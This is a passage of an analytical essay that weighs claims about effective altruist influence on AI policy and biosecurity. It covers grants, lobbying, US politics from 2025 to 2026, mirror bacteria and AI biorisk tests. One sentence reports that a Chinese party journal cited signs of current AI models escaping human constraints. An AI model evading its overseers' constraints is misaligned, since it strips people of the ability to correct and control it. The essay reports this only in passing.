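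National security officials who had never heard of longtermism also wanted the restrictions, because advanced chips have military uses. The policy fits Gleiberman's argument poorly, because it stops willing customers from buying the hardware that AI needs and costs Nvidia, the leading chipmaker, a lot of money. She could answer that it helps American companies stay ahead and encourages China to develop its own chips, which may be true. But someone who only wanted superhuman AI as soon as possible would have little reason to keep chips from a country of a billion people.

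### The sums in proportion

| Spending | Amount |
|---|---|
| AI safety philanthropy, worldwide (Longterm Wiki) | $110–130 million in 2024 |
| Congressional fellowships from effective altruist and longtermist non-profits (Hendrix) | $10 million a year |
| Federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, on all subjects (Lazzaro) | nearly $69 million in 2022 |
| Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations | $500 million over five years, promised in October 2025 |
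| Alphabet's research and development, on all subjects | about $49 billion in 2024 |

The fellowship figure comes from Jacob Metcalf, the other editor of the *First Monday* special issue, who mentioned it on Hendrix's podcast without giving a source. If he is right, five technology companies spent about seven times as much on lobbying. That lobbying covered everything from tax to app stores, so they spent much less than that on AI. A dollar spent on a fellow also buys more influence than a dollar spent on a lobbyist, because a fellow already works in the senator's office and may write the senator's briefing, while a lobbyist has to ask for a meeting. Metcalf worried that the fellowships crowd out other views of the technology.

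Effective altruists' influence on AI research looks tiny beside the industry's. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spends about $135 million a day on research and development, more than AI safety philanthropy spends in a year. Most of that doesn't go to AI, but even a tenth of Alphabet's annual research and development spending would be forty times the philanthropic total. If AI safety grants made AI arrive sooner, they did so mostly before Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019. Since then, the grants have been too small for the money itself to matter much, but they could still have an effect if they fund inexpensive safety research that turns out to be commercially valuable, as training on human preferences did.

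Humanity AI includes the Ford and MacArthur foundations and supports work on democracy, jobs, education and culture. If it spends evenly, it will provide $100 million a year, nearly as much as all AI safety philanthropy in 2024. In 2023, Gleiberman could fairly have said that people worried about extinction had much richer patrons than people worried about discrimination. The gap has clearly narrowed since then, although the two totals are defined differently. For example, a grant to teach artists about AI would count only towards Humanity AI's total.

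### The backlash against "doomers"

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. His administration then restructured the US AI Safety Institute, which tested advanced models, and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). David Sacks, an investor who became the president's adviser on AI, and Sriram Krishnan, formerly of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, produced a national plan to speed up AI. At its launch that July, Vice President JD Vance got a standing ovation and warned against regulating "ourselves to death" (Fortune, 2025). In October, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that would hurt its smaller competitors.

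These opponents describe the same network that Gleiberman does and cite some of the same evidence: Open Philanthropy's grants, Horizon's fellows and the links to Anthropic. But they conclude that effective altruists are holding AI back. Both accounts could be partly right, since warnings might have attracted money in 2015 and prompted rules in 2023, but the network can't both speed AI up and slow it down on balance. Investors who make money from faster AI have a strong incentive to know which it does, and by 2025 many of them treated effective altruists as an obstacle. They may have misjudged the network's effect, or they may resent the rules and forget who helped to start the companies. If Gleiberman's thesis were right, though, one would expect them to view effective altruists more favourably.

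People concerned about present harms also lost ground, because the revocation ended Biden's instructions on hiring and housing as well as those on catastrophic risks. In December 2025, Trump signed another order, this one aimed at state AI laws. In *Trump signs executive order on 'national framework' for AI regulation* (2025), the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, said the order was "exactly the opposite" of what the country needed.

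### Campaign money

Effective altruists' first big attempt to win an election failed. In 2022 a political action committee that Bankman-Fried financed spent more than $10 million to get Carrick Flynn, a researcher formerly at CSET, the Democratic nomination for a seat in Oregon. Flynn campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics and got about half as many votes as the winner. Many voters had seen so many advertisements for him that the spending became an issue.

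The industry followed with a much larger effort in August 2025, when Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured light regulation. That is about as much as philanthropists spent on AI safety worldwide in 2024. Two former congressmen, a Democrat and a Republican, set up a rival network called Public First to support safety rules, and Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026. Anthropic's donation is hard to classify because effective altruists helped to start the firm and it says it fears the technology, but it might also gain from rules that it can afford to follow more easily than small rivals can.

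Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. Transformer's analysis that month, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, concluded that the AI industry's political groups had done poorly and the pro-safety groups well. It judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. It also found that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In a landslide, groups that backed the winning side can look effective even if their spending changed no results. Comparing similar districts that did and didn't receive the money would be a better test of their influence.

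### What moved policy

The table lists several policies supported by effective altruists or by organisations they funded. It also lists other pressures that influenced those policies, because two things that happen together may have a common cause.

| Policy | Outcome | Other pressures |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on selling chips to China | Adopted in 2022, partly relaxed in 2025 | Military rivalry, and later Nvidia's lobbying |
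| Six-month pause in training the largest models | No government or leading company adopted it | Competition between companies |
| Safety section of Biden's order | Adopted in 2023, revoked in 2025 | ChatGPT, and the companies' own promises |
| California's first catastrophic risk bill, SB 1047 | Passed in 2024, then vetoed | Opposition from OpenAI, Google, Meta and investors |
| California's SB 53 | Signed in 2025 | An expert report that the governor had commissioned |
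| Keeping state AI laws | The Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 against blocking them | Republican governors, child-safety campaigners |

Advocates did best when more powerful people wanted the same thing. The chip controls passed with support from defence officials and weakened when Nvidia had influence with the president. In August 2025 Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to make chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. The Senate added it to its annual defence bill, but negotiators left it out of the final version that December. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped write Banks's bill.

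SB 1047, a California AI safety bill, was the clearest defeat for advocates. Open Philanthropy had funded the Center for AI Safety, whose political arm sponsored the bill. A milder bill, SB 53, became law a year later. Advocates had put AI safety on California's agenda, but they could not control how strict the law would be.

An even better test came in 2026, when effective altruists had very little access to the White House. In April, Anthropic restricted a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected organisations because it was so good at hacking. Fortune's *Trump administration embraces AI oversight policies it once rejected* (2026) reported that within weeks the administration was considering oversight broadly like the Biden policies it had attacked. One option was an executive order bringing officials and companies together, according to Fortune's *Trump's AI policy team is on the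 cusp of implementing many Biden-era policies* (2026).

By then, links to effective altruism were, if anything, a handicap. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that the administration had dropped a plan to put a former Anthropic employee in charge of CAISI. The job went to Chris Fall, an Energy Department official from Trump's first term. By June the main argument was between the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) reported that Bessent's side thought Cairncross was not acting urgently enough. If policy depended mainly on placing sympathetic staff, it should have moved further from effective altruists' views in this period, but it moved towards them because of a model's frightening capabilities.

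Earlier advocacy probably still influenced the response. CAISI existed because Biden's officials had set up a body to test models, and safety researchers had spent years developing the tests. Governments that want to act after a shock usually adopt a plan somebody has already written. Gleiberman could add that the company behind the frightening model grew out of the same movement as the plan, which supports her argument more strongly than anything in the grants to RAND or Horizon.

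People with no ties to the movement have also come to fear advanced AI. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists who made modern AI possible, both said in 2023 that the speed of recent progress had changed their minds. At the British summit that year, China signed a declaration recognising that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?*, an essay warning that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. That phrase may have come from Western writers, since a British mathematician introduced the idea in 1965. But the essay also cited signs that current models are already escaping human constraints, which officials in Beijing could read about in the news.

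## Funding and influence in biosecurity

Gleiberman's longest list of grants concerns biology rather than AI. She writes that many of Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants "go toward pre-emptively developing novel biotechnologies", supposedly so that they are developed safely. She adds that effective altruists also see danger in not developing synthetic biology, the engineering of living things for new purposes.

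### When not building counts as a risk

Her evidence for the second claim is a 2021 research agenda by legal scholars. They list ways synthetic biology might help with climate change, food, clean water and health care, and warn that its "suboptimal development could represent permanent loss of great potential". They call this a "p-risk", where the p stands for potential.

This is Bostrom's idea of existential risk applied to biology, so Gleiberman is right that the idea had reached the movement's writing on the subject. But any aid agency would want the benefits in the passage, and development could be "suboptimal" without failing entirely, for example if only rich countries could afford the technology. The scholars then ask how taxes, subsidies and patents might steer the market.

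People with no interest in transhumanism also see danger in falling behind in biotechnology. *Biosecurity Really* (2025), from the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford, argues that the United States would face greater biosecurity risks if it lost its leadership in the field, partly because it needs that leadership to dissuade others from causing harm. Someone who accepts this argument has a reason to fund biotechnology even if they don't care about becoming posthuman.

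### Five recipients

Gleiberman illustrates her first claim with grants to five recipients, plus $85,000 for a course that Kevin Esvelt co-taught at MIT. The last column of the table shows how the funder classified each grant.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Esvelt's laboratory at MIT | $4.7 million in four grants | Catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare at first, then biosecurity | $1.0 million global catastrophic risks, $3.7 million biosecurity |
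| Boston biosecurity hub | $5.3 million | Shared offices | Biosecurity |
| Ed Boyden's group at MIT | $3.0 million | Brain research | Scientific research |
| Arc Institute | $24 million | General support for biomedical research | None stated; not described as biosecurity |
| Irina Conboy's laboratory at Berkeley | $8.3 million in three grants | Biology of ageing | Scientific research |

Only about $9.1 million (20 per cent) of this $45.4 million came from the biosecurity programme. Gleiberman could have noticed the problem from her own reference list, where the web addresses for Boyden and Conboy contain the words "scientific-research".

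Most of the $9.1 million paid for office space and early detection of outbreaks. Open Philanthropy described the Boston hub as a coworking space for teams working on biosecurity, including Esvelt's. Whether the hub advances new biotechnology depends on what its tenants do there. The largest grant to Esvelt's laboratory, $2.6 million in December 2022, was mainly for early detection, according to Open Philanthropy. Researchers can, for example, sequence the genetic material in a city's sewage to detect a new pathogen before hospitals fill up. This may require new technology, but sewage tests can't be used to start a pandemic.

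The other grants to Esvelt were less specific. Open Philanthropy gave him $1 million in 2019 for research on catastrophic risks, global health and animal welfare, and another $1 million in 2021 for biosecurity topics. It gave a further $100,000 through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports university researchers. Gleiberman's total excludes four Open Philanthropy grants worth $451,571 for the charity's collaboration with Esvelt's group, and a later Open Philanthropy gift of $264,000.

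Esvelt fits her description in one respect. He helped invent gene drives, which spread an engineered trait through a wild population, so the donor was supporting somebody who develops powerful biotechnology. But he has also tried to stop other people's research. In August 2022 he warned a Senate subcommittee against efforts to find out which viruses could cause pandemics, because the answers would help attackers. The American government had recently started a $125 million programme to look for unknown viruses in wild animals, and ended it early, in 2023.

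### The science grants

Gleiberman describes Boyden's brain mapping as the first step towards digital minds, and Bostrom did once imagine copying a brain by recording all its connections. In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave Boyden's group a further $3 million for expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that a microscope can show finer detail. Open Philanthropy hoped the method would offer a cheap way to map the connections between brain cells. Good Ventures lists the grant under scientific research and mentions possible benefits for many areas of brain research. Neuroscientists studying diseases also want such maps, so the grant is weak evidence that anyone was planning digital minds.

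The Conboy grants fit her argument better because they fund research on ageing, de Grey's old cause. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $5 million for basic research that might lead to treatments for conditions such as cancer and heart disease, and said its advisers had found nothing more promising in the field. In 2019 it paid $304,000 for a small trial of a procedure that filters patients' blood. The latest grant, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *University of California, Berkeley — Aging Research (Irina Conboy) (2023)*, was $3 million, under "Transformative Basic Science".

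Another critique, the Center for Genetics and Society's *The transhumanist philosopher, Silicon Valley money, and lab-made gametes*, connects Bostrom's ideas with interest in making eggs and sperm in a laboratory. Such techniques could help infertile couples, but they could also let parents choose among many more embryos. In 2023, Open Philanthropy gave the University of Michigan $2 million for research on how eggs or sperm develop, through the same programme that funded Conboy. That programme also supported two tuberculosis projects at the University of Washington, worth $2.9 million together. Open Philanthropy therefore funds some research that transhumanists would welcome, but does so openly as science.

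The Arc Institute is a much better example for Gleiberman's argument now than when she wrote. Good Ventures' *Arc Institute — General Support* records $24 million over eight years for a new organisation that gives biologists unrestricted funding. In September 2025, researchers at Arc and Stanford announced that they had used AI to design working bacteriophages, viruses that infect only bacteria. Richard Moulange, who works on the biological risks of AI, told 80,000 Hours that AI-designed bacteriophages had outperformed the best natural ones. He called the prospect of engineering whole genomes revolutionary and counted the result among the evidence that AI creates a real biosecurity problem.

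The donor therefore funds biosecurity work and also helped pay for an institute whose research worries people in that field. Arc took precautions, such as excluding viruses that infect people from its main model's training data. It also started with about $650 million in promised donations, so it would almost certainly have existed without Good Ventures' 4 per cent.

### What the biosecurity programme pays for

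According to Coefficient Giving's *Biosecurity & Pandemic Preparedness*, the programme has made more than 140 grants worth over $260 million. The biosecurity grants on Gleiberman's list come to less than 4 per cent of that.

Much of the remaining funding goes to governance and protection. One recurring project is DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check who their customers are and what they are buying. Screening makes biotechnology slightly slower and less convenient, so it would be an odd choice for a funder secretly trying to promote biotechnology. The programme also supports stockpiles of masks for essential workers and far-UVC, a kind of ultraviolet light that can disinfect the air in occupied rooms.

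Open Philanthropy also spends heavily on policy groups. It gave $4.6 million to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, which advises on American policy, and $4 million to SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded to develop protective technologies and policy proposals. It gave $198,000 to support a Stanford biosecurity workshop that congressional staff attended. Other grants on its list range from $400,000 for international discussions of how to govern the life sciences to $7,500 for a networking event. Gleiberman could fairly describe these grants as attempts to influence policy, but they don't pay anyone to build new organisms.

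Her claim about new biotechnology fits a different set of grants, which she doesn't discuss. Open Philanthropy's science team had its own biosecurity portfolio of 16 grants, worth more than $36 million, for the basic science of infectious disease and for new tests and treatments. In 2019 Open Philanthropy also awarded $17.5 million to Sherlock Biosciences, a company developing diagnostic tests from gene-editing tools. In May 2020 Sherlock's COVID-19 test became the first of this kind to receive emergency authorisation in the United States. This funding supported new biotechnology in the name of biosecurity, as she describes, though many people would consider it money well spent.

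The programme has recently moved further from her description. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* (2026) puts new medical treatments outside its main priorities and asks for cheaper, simpler tools, such as air filters made from household cloth, a gel that disinfects a room by evaporating, and a cheap device for checking whether a mask works. Simple protection has an advantage against an attacker because a good mask filters out almost any germ, while a vaccine has to match a particular one.

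### Small beside governments, large in its own corner

When it announced the call for proposals in April, Coefficient Giving (2026) said it expected to give more than $100 million to biosecurity that year. That would be a large increase for a programme whose recorded giving totals about $260 million. But the world spends very roughly $130 billion a year on biosecurity, broadly defined to include most work on preventing disease outbreaks, which is about 1,300 times what Coefficient Giving expected to give. The Pandemic Fund (2026), which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks, allocated $499.6 million at a single board meeting that February.

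Philanthropists together give about $1 billion a year to biosecurity, broadly defined. The largest donors, the Wellcome Trust and the Gates Foundation, mostly fund work such as disease surveillance and vaccines. Few philanthropists concentrate on engineered pandemics that could destroy civilisation. In *Global Catastrophic Biological Risks*, Ruhl argues that governments and traditional donors neglect the worst threats even after COVID-19. He later joined Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team, so he isn't a neutral judge. But his argument explains how a donor can spend very little compared with total public health funding and still dominate one part of the field.

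### The warning about mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same form of each basic type. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms. Nobody has made one, and the scientists thought it would take at least a decade. They feared that immune systems would often fail to recognise mirror bacteria and that natural predators would fail to control them, so the bacteria might spread through people, animals and plants.

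The scientists asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to pay for attempts, unless strong new evidence showed that the fears were mistaken. They published a technical report of about 300 pages so that others could check their reasoning.

Some of the signatories had ties to effective altruist money, including Esvelt and Tom Inglesby, whose health security centre at Johns Hopkins had received large grants from Open Philanthropy. But the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter also signed, as did Craig Venter, who led the private effort to sequence the human genome. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who hopes to reverse ageing and revive the mammoth, signed too. So did Kate Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota who had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up.

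Scientists continued the discussion at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June 2025. They still have to decide which mirror-image molecules researchers may make, because some could become long-lasting medicines. Coefficient Giving has supported the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which organises such discussions, and its 2026 call invited projects to "ensure mirror life remains out of reach".

The people who warned about mirror life asked that nobody build it, which doesn't fit the pattern Gleiberman calls inoculation. Her draft predates the warning by twenty months, but it implies that people in this circle who warn about a technology will offer to build a safe version. If the people who gave this warning had seen every abandoned technology as lost potential, they would have proposed a well-funded mirror life programme run by careful people.

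They also answered the familiar objection that a ban stops only well-intentioned researchers. Such researchers are a large part of the danger from mirror bacteria, because making them would take years of expert work that few terrorists could manage. If those researchers agree to stop, most of the risk may go away.

Gleiberman could reply that giving up mirror bacteria is easy. No company sells them, and they have never been part of the transhumanist programme. This is a good reply, since a movement might oppose a technology it doesn't want and still promote the ones it does. The case refutes only the broader claim that these warnings always help get the technology built. A stricter test would be whether the same donors would oppose a biotechnology they hoped to benefit from, such as powerful AI models for designing organisms.

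### Objections from biosecurity scholars

Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological weapons policy at King's College London, criticised Open Philanthropy's influence in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019. She pointed out that biosecurity covers natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents, carelessness and deliberate attacks, and that global catastrophes are among the least likely risks in the field. Yet Open Philanthropy's new funding was absorbing much of the field's experienced research capacity. She thought heavy investment in one kind of risk might "irreversibly transform the field's collective thinking".

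Lentzos's argument doesn't depend on anyone having a hidden motive. A sincere donor who cares most about extinction can still draw a cholera expert towards engineered plagues, and the loss to cholera research is the same. An effective altruist who spoke to biosecurity researchers at the time reported that some established scholars had changed direction. The researchers were pleased with the new funder but uneasy about how quickly the fundable topics had changed.

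Supporters of Open Philanthropy replied that the field could grow. If a grant trains somebody who would otherwise have worked in another field, cholera research loses nobody. The programme does pay for fellowships and courses, so this is plausible over ten years but less convincing over two, because nobody can train an experienced virologist that fast.

They also disagreed with Lentzos about what a low probability implies. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs the programme, puts the chance that a biological catastrophe will cause human extinction within our lifetimes at 1 to 3 per cent. At that level, worst cases would deserve much attention even if ordinary outbreaks are far more common. Lentzos has long doubted that terrorists could easily use synthetic biology, or would want to, and she worries that talk of terrorists distracts from state weapons programmes. If she is right about terrorists,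 an estimate that depends on them should be much lower.

Outsiders find it hard to settle this because some of the evidence is secret. Biosecurity researchers sensibly avoid publishing details that might help an attacker, but this means a donor can ask for money and trust without giving the public its full reasons. The mirror bacteria report was a useful exception because scientists could explain why the organism might be dangerous without explaining how to make it, and people outside the movement could join the argument.

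Dependence on one donor is a separate problem, and Lentzos was right to raise it. She noted that Open Philanthropy had become powerful in international biosecurity faster than scholars could study its effects, and that it answers to no government. Its defenders said that governments think only as far as the next election and that future generations can't vote. This is a reason to have funders besides governments, but not to rely on a single one. Even if a dominant donor is wise, a researcher who disagrees with it has fewer places to seek funding.

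Government funding can be unreliable too. In August 2025 the US health department cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine development projects worth nearly $500 million. That is almost twice the $260 million that Coefficient Giving has recorded in biosecurity grants, so private donors could not easily have filled the gap.

### What COVID-19 adds

Open Philanthropy began working on biosecurity five years before COVID-19. The pandemic confirmed its view that governments were badly prepared. Hospitals ran short of masks within weeks, which is one reason stockpiling them now seems sensible.

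But COVID-19 didn't confirm the donor's particular worry. It came nowhere near causing human extinction, and there is no good evidence that anyone released it deliberately, although scientists still argue over whether it came from animals or a laboratory accident. Someone who had prepared only for the kinds of outbreak that Lentzos considered likely would also have been ready for COVID-19. Clean air and masks help against both ordinary and extreme outbreaks, so the choice between the two matters less for these measures than for work such as studies of terrorist motives.

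The pandemic also complicates Gleiberman's objection to new biotechnology. Vaccinations began less than a year after scientists published the virus's genome, and one widely cited estimate is that vaccines prevented about 20 million deaths in their first year. Her objection would have applied to a biosecurity programme that funded mRNA technology in 2015, even though that programme would have done enormous good. Whether a grant creates new technology is therefore a poor guide to whether it makes people safer. Research that makes a dangerous germ in order to study it is much harder to defend, because an accident could cause the kind of pandemic the research is meant to prevent.

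### How much AI helps beginners

The newest argument for preparing for engineered pandemics is that AI could give ordinary people the skills of a trained biologist. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that the United States alone produces nearly 10,000 biology PhDs a year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. The deadliest in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at CSET, told Transformer that having the skills doesn't necessarily mean wanting to use them.

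Few people want to start a pandemic, but that offers less protection if the number who could start one grows quickly. Suppose that 500,000 people have the necessary skills and that each has a one-in-ten-million chance of trying in any year. That would mean an average of one attempt every twenty years. If AI gave the same skills to 50 million people who were equally unlikely to try, there would be about five attempts a year. The numbers are invented, but they show why it matters so much whether AI gives people these skills.

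Tests of knowledge suggest that AI might be able to help with practical virology work. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test consists of difficult questions about practical laboratory problems. In results published in April 2025, expert virologists correctly answered about 22 per cent of the questions in their own specialities, while an OpenAI model scored about 44 per cent on the test. Open Philanthropy's *SecureBio — AI Benchmark Improvements* records a grant of $37,000 towards measuring how experts performed. Open Philanthropy was therefore helping to fund both warnings about AI and evidence on whether those warnings were justified. That is a reason for others to repeat the test, though the comparison with human experts also made the results easier to judge.

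A laboratory trial, by contrast, found no clear benefit from AI. Active Site, a research non-profit, published the trial in February 2026. In it, 153 people with little experience spent up to eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks relevant to virology. Some could use mid-2025 AI models, while the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group completed the core set of tasks, compared with nearly 7 per cent of the internet group. The AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, but chance could explain the differences.

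By mid-2025, AI was much better at answering questions about laboratory work than at turning beginners into competent laboratory workers. This supports Lentzos's earlier point that biology takes practice, at least for the models in the trial. Developers have since released far stronger models. The trial also left out people with some training, whom AI may help more than beginners because they can recognise a good answer and act on it. In its 2026 call, Coefficient Giving asks for studies of whether AI can help experts with dangerous new work, and for evaluations "credible enough to unambiguously prompt action".
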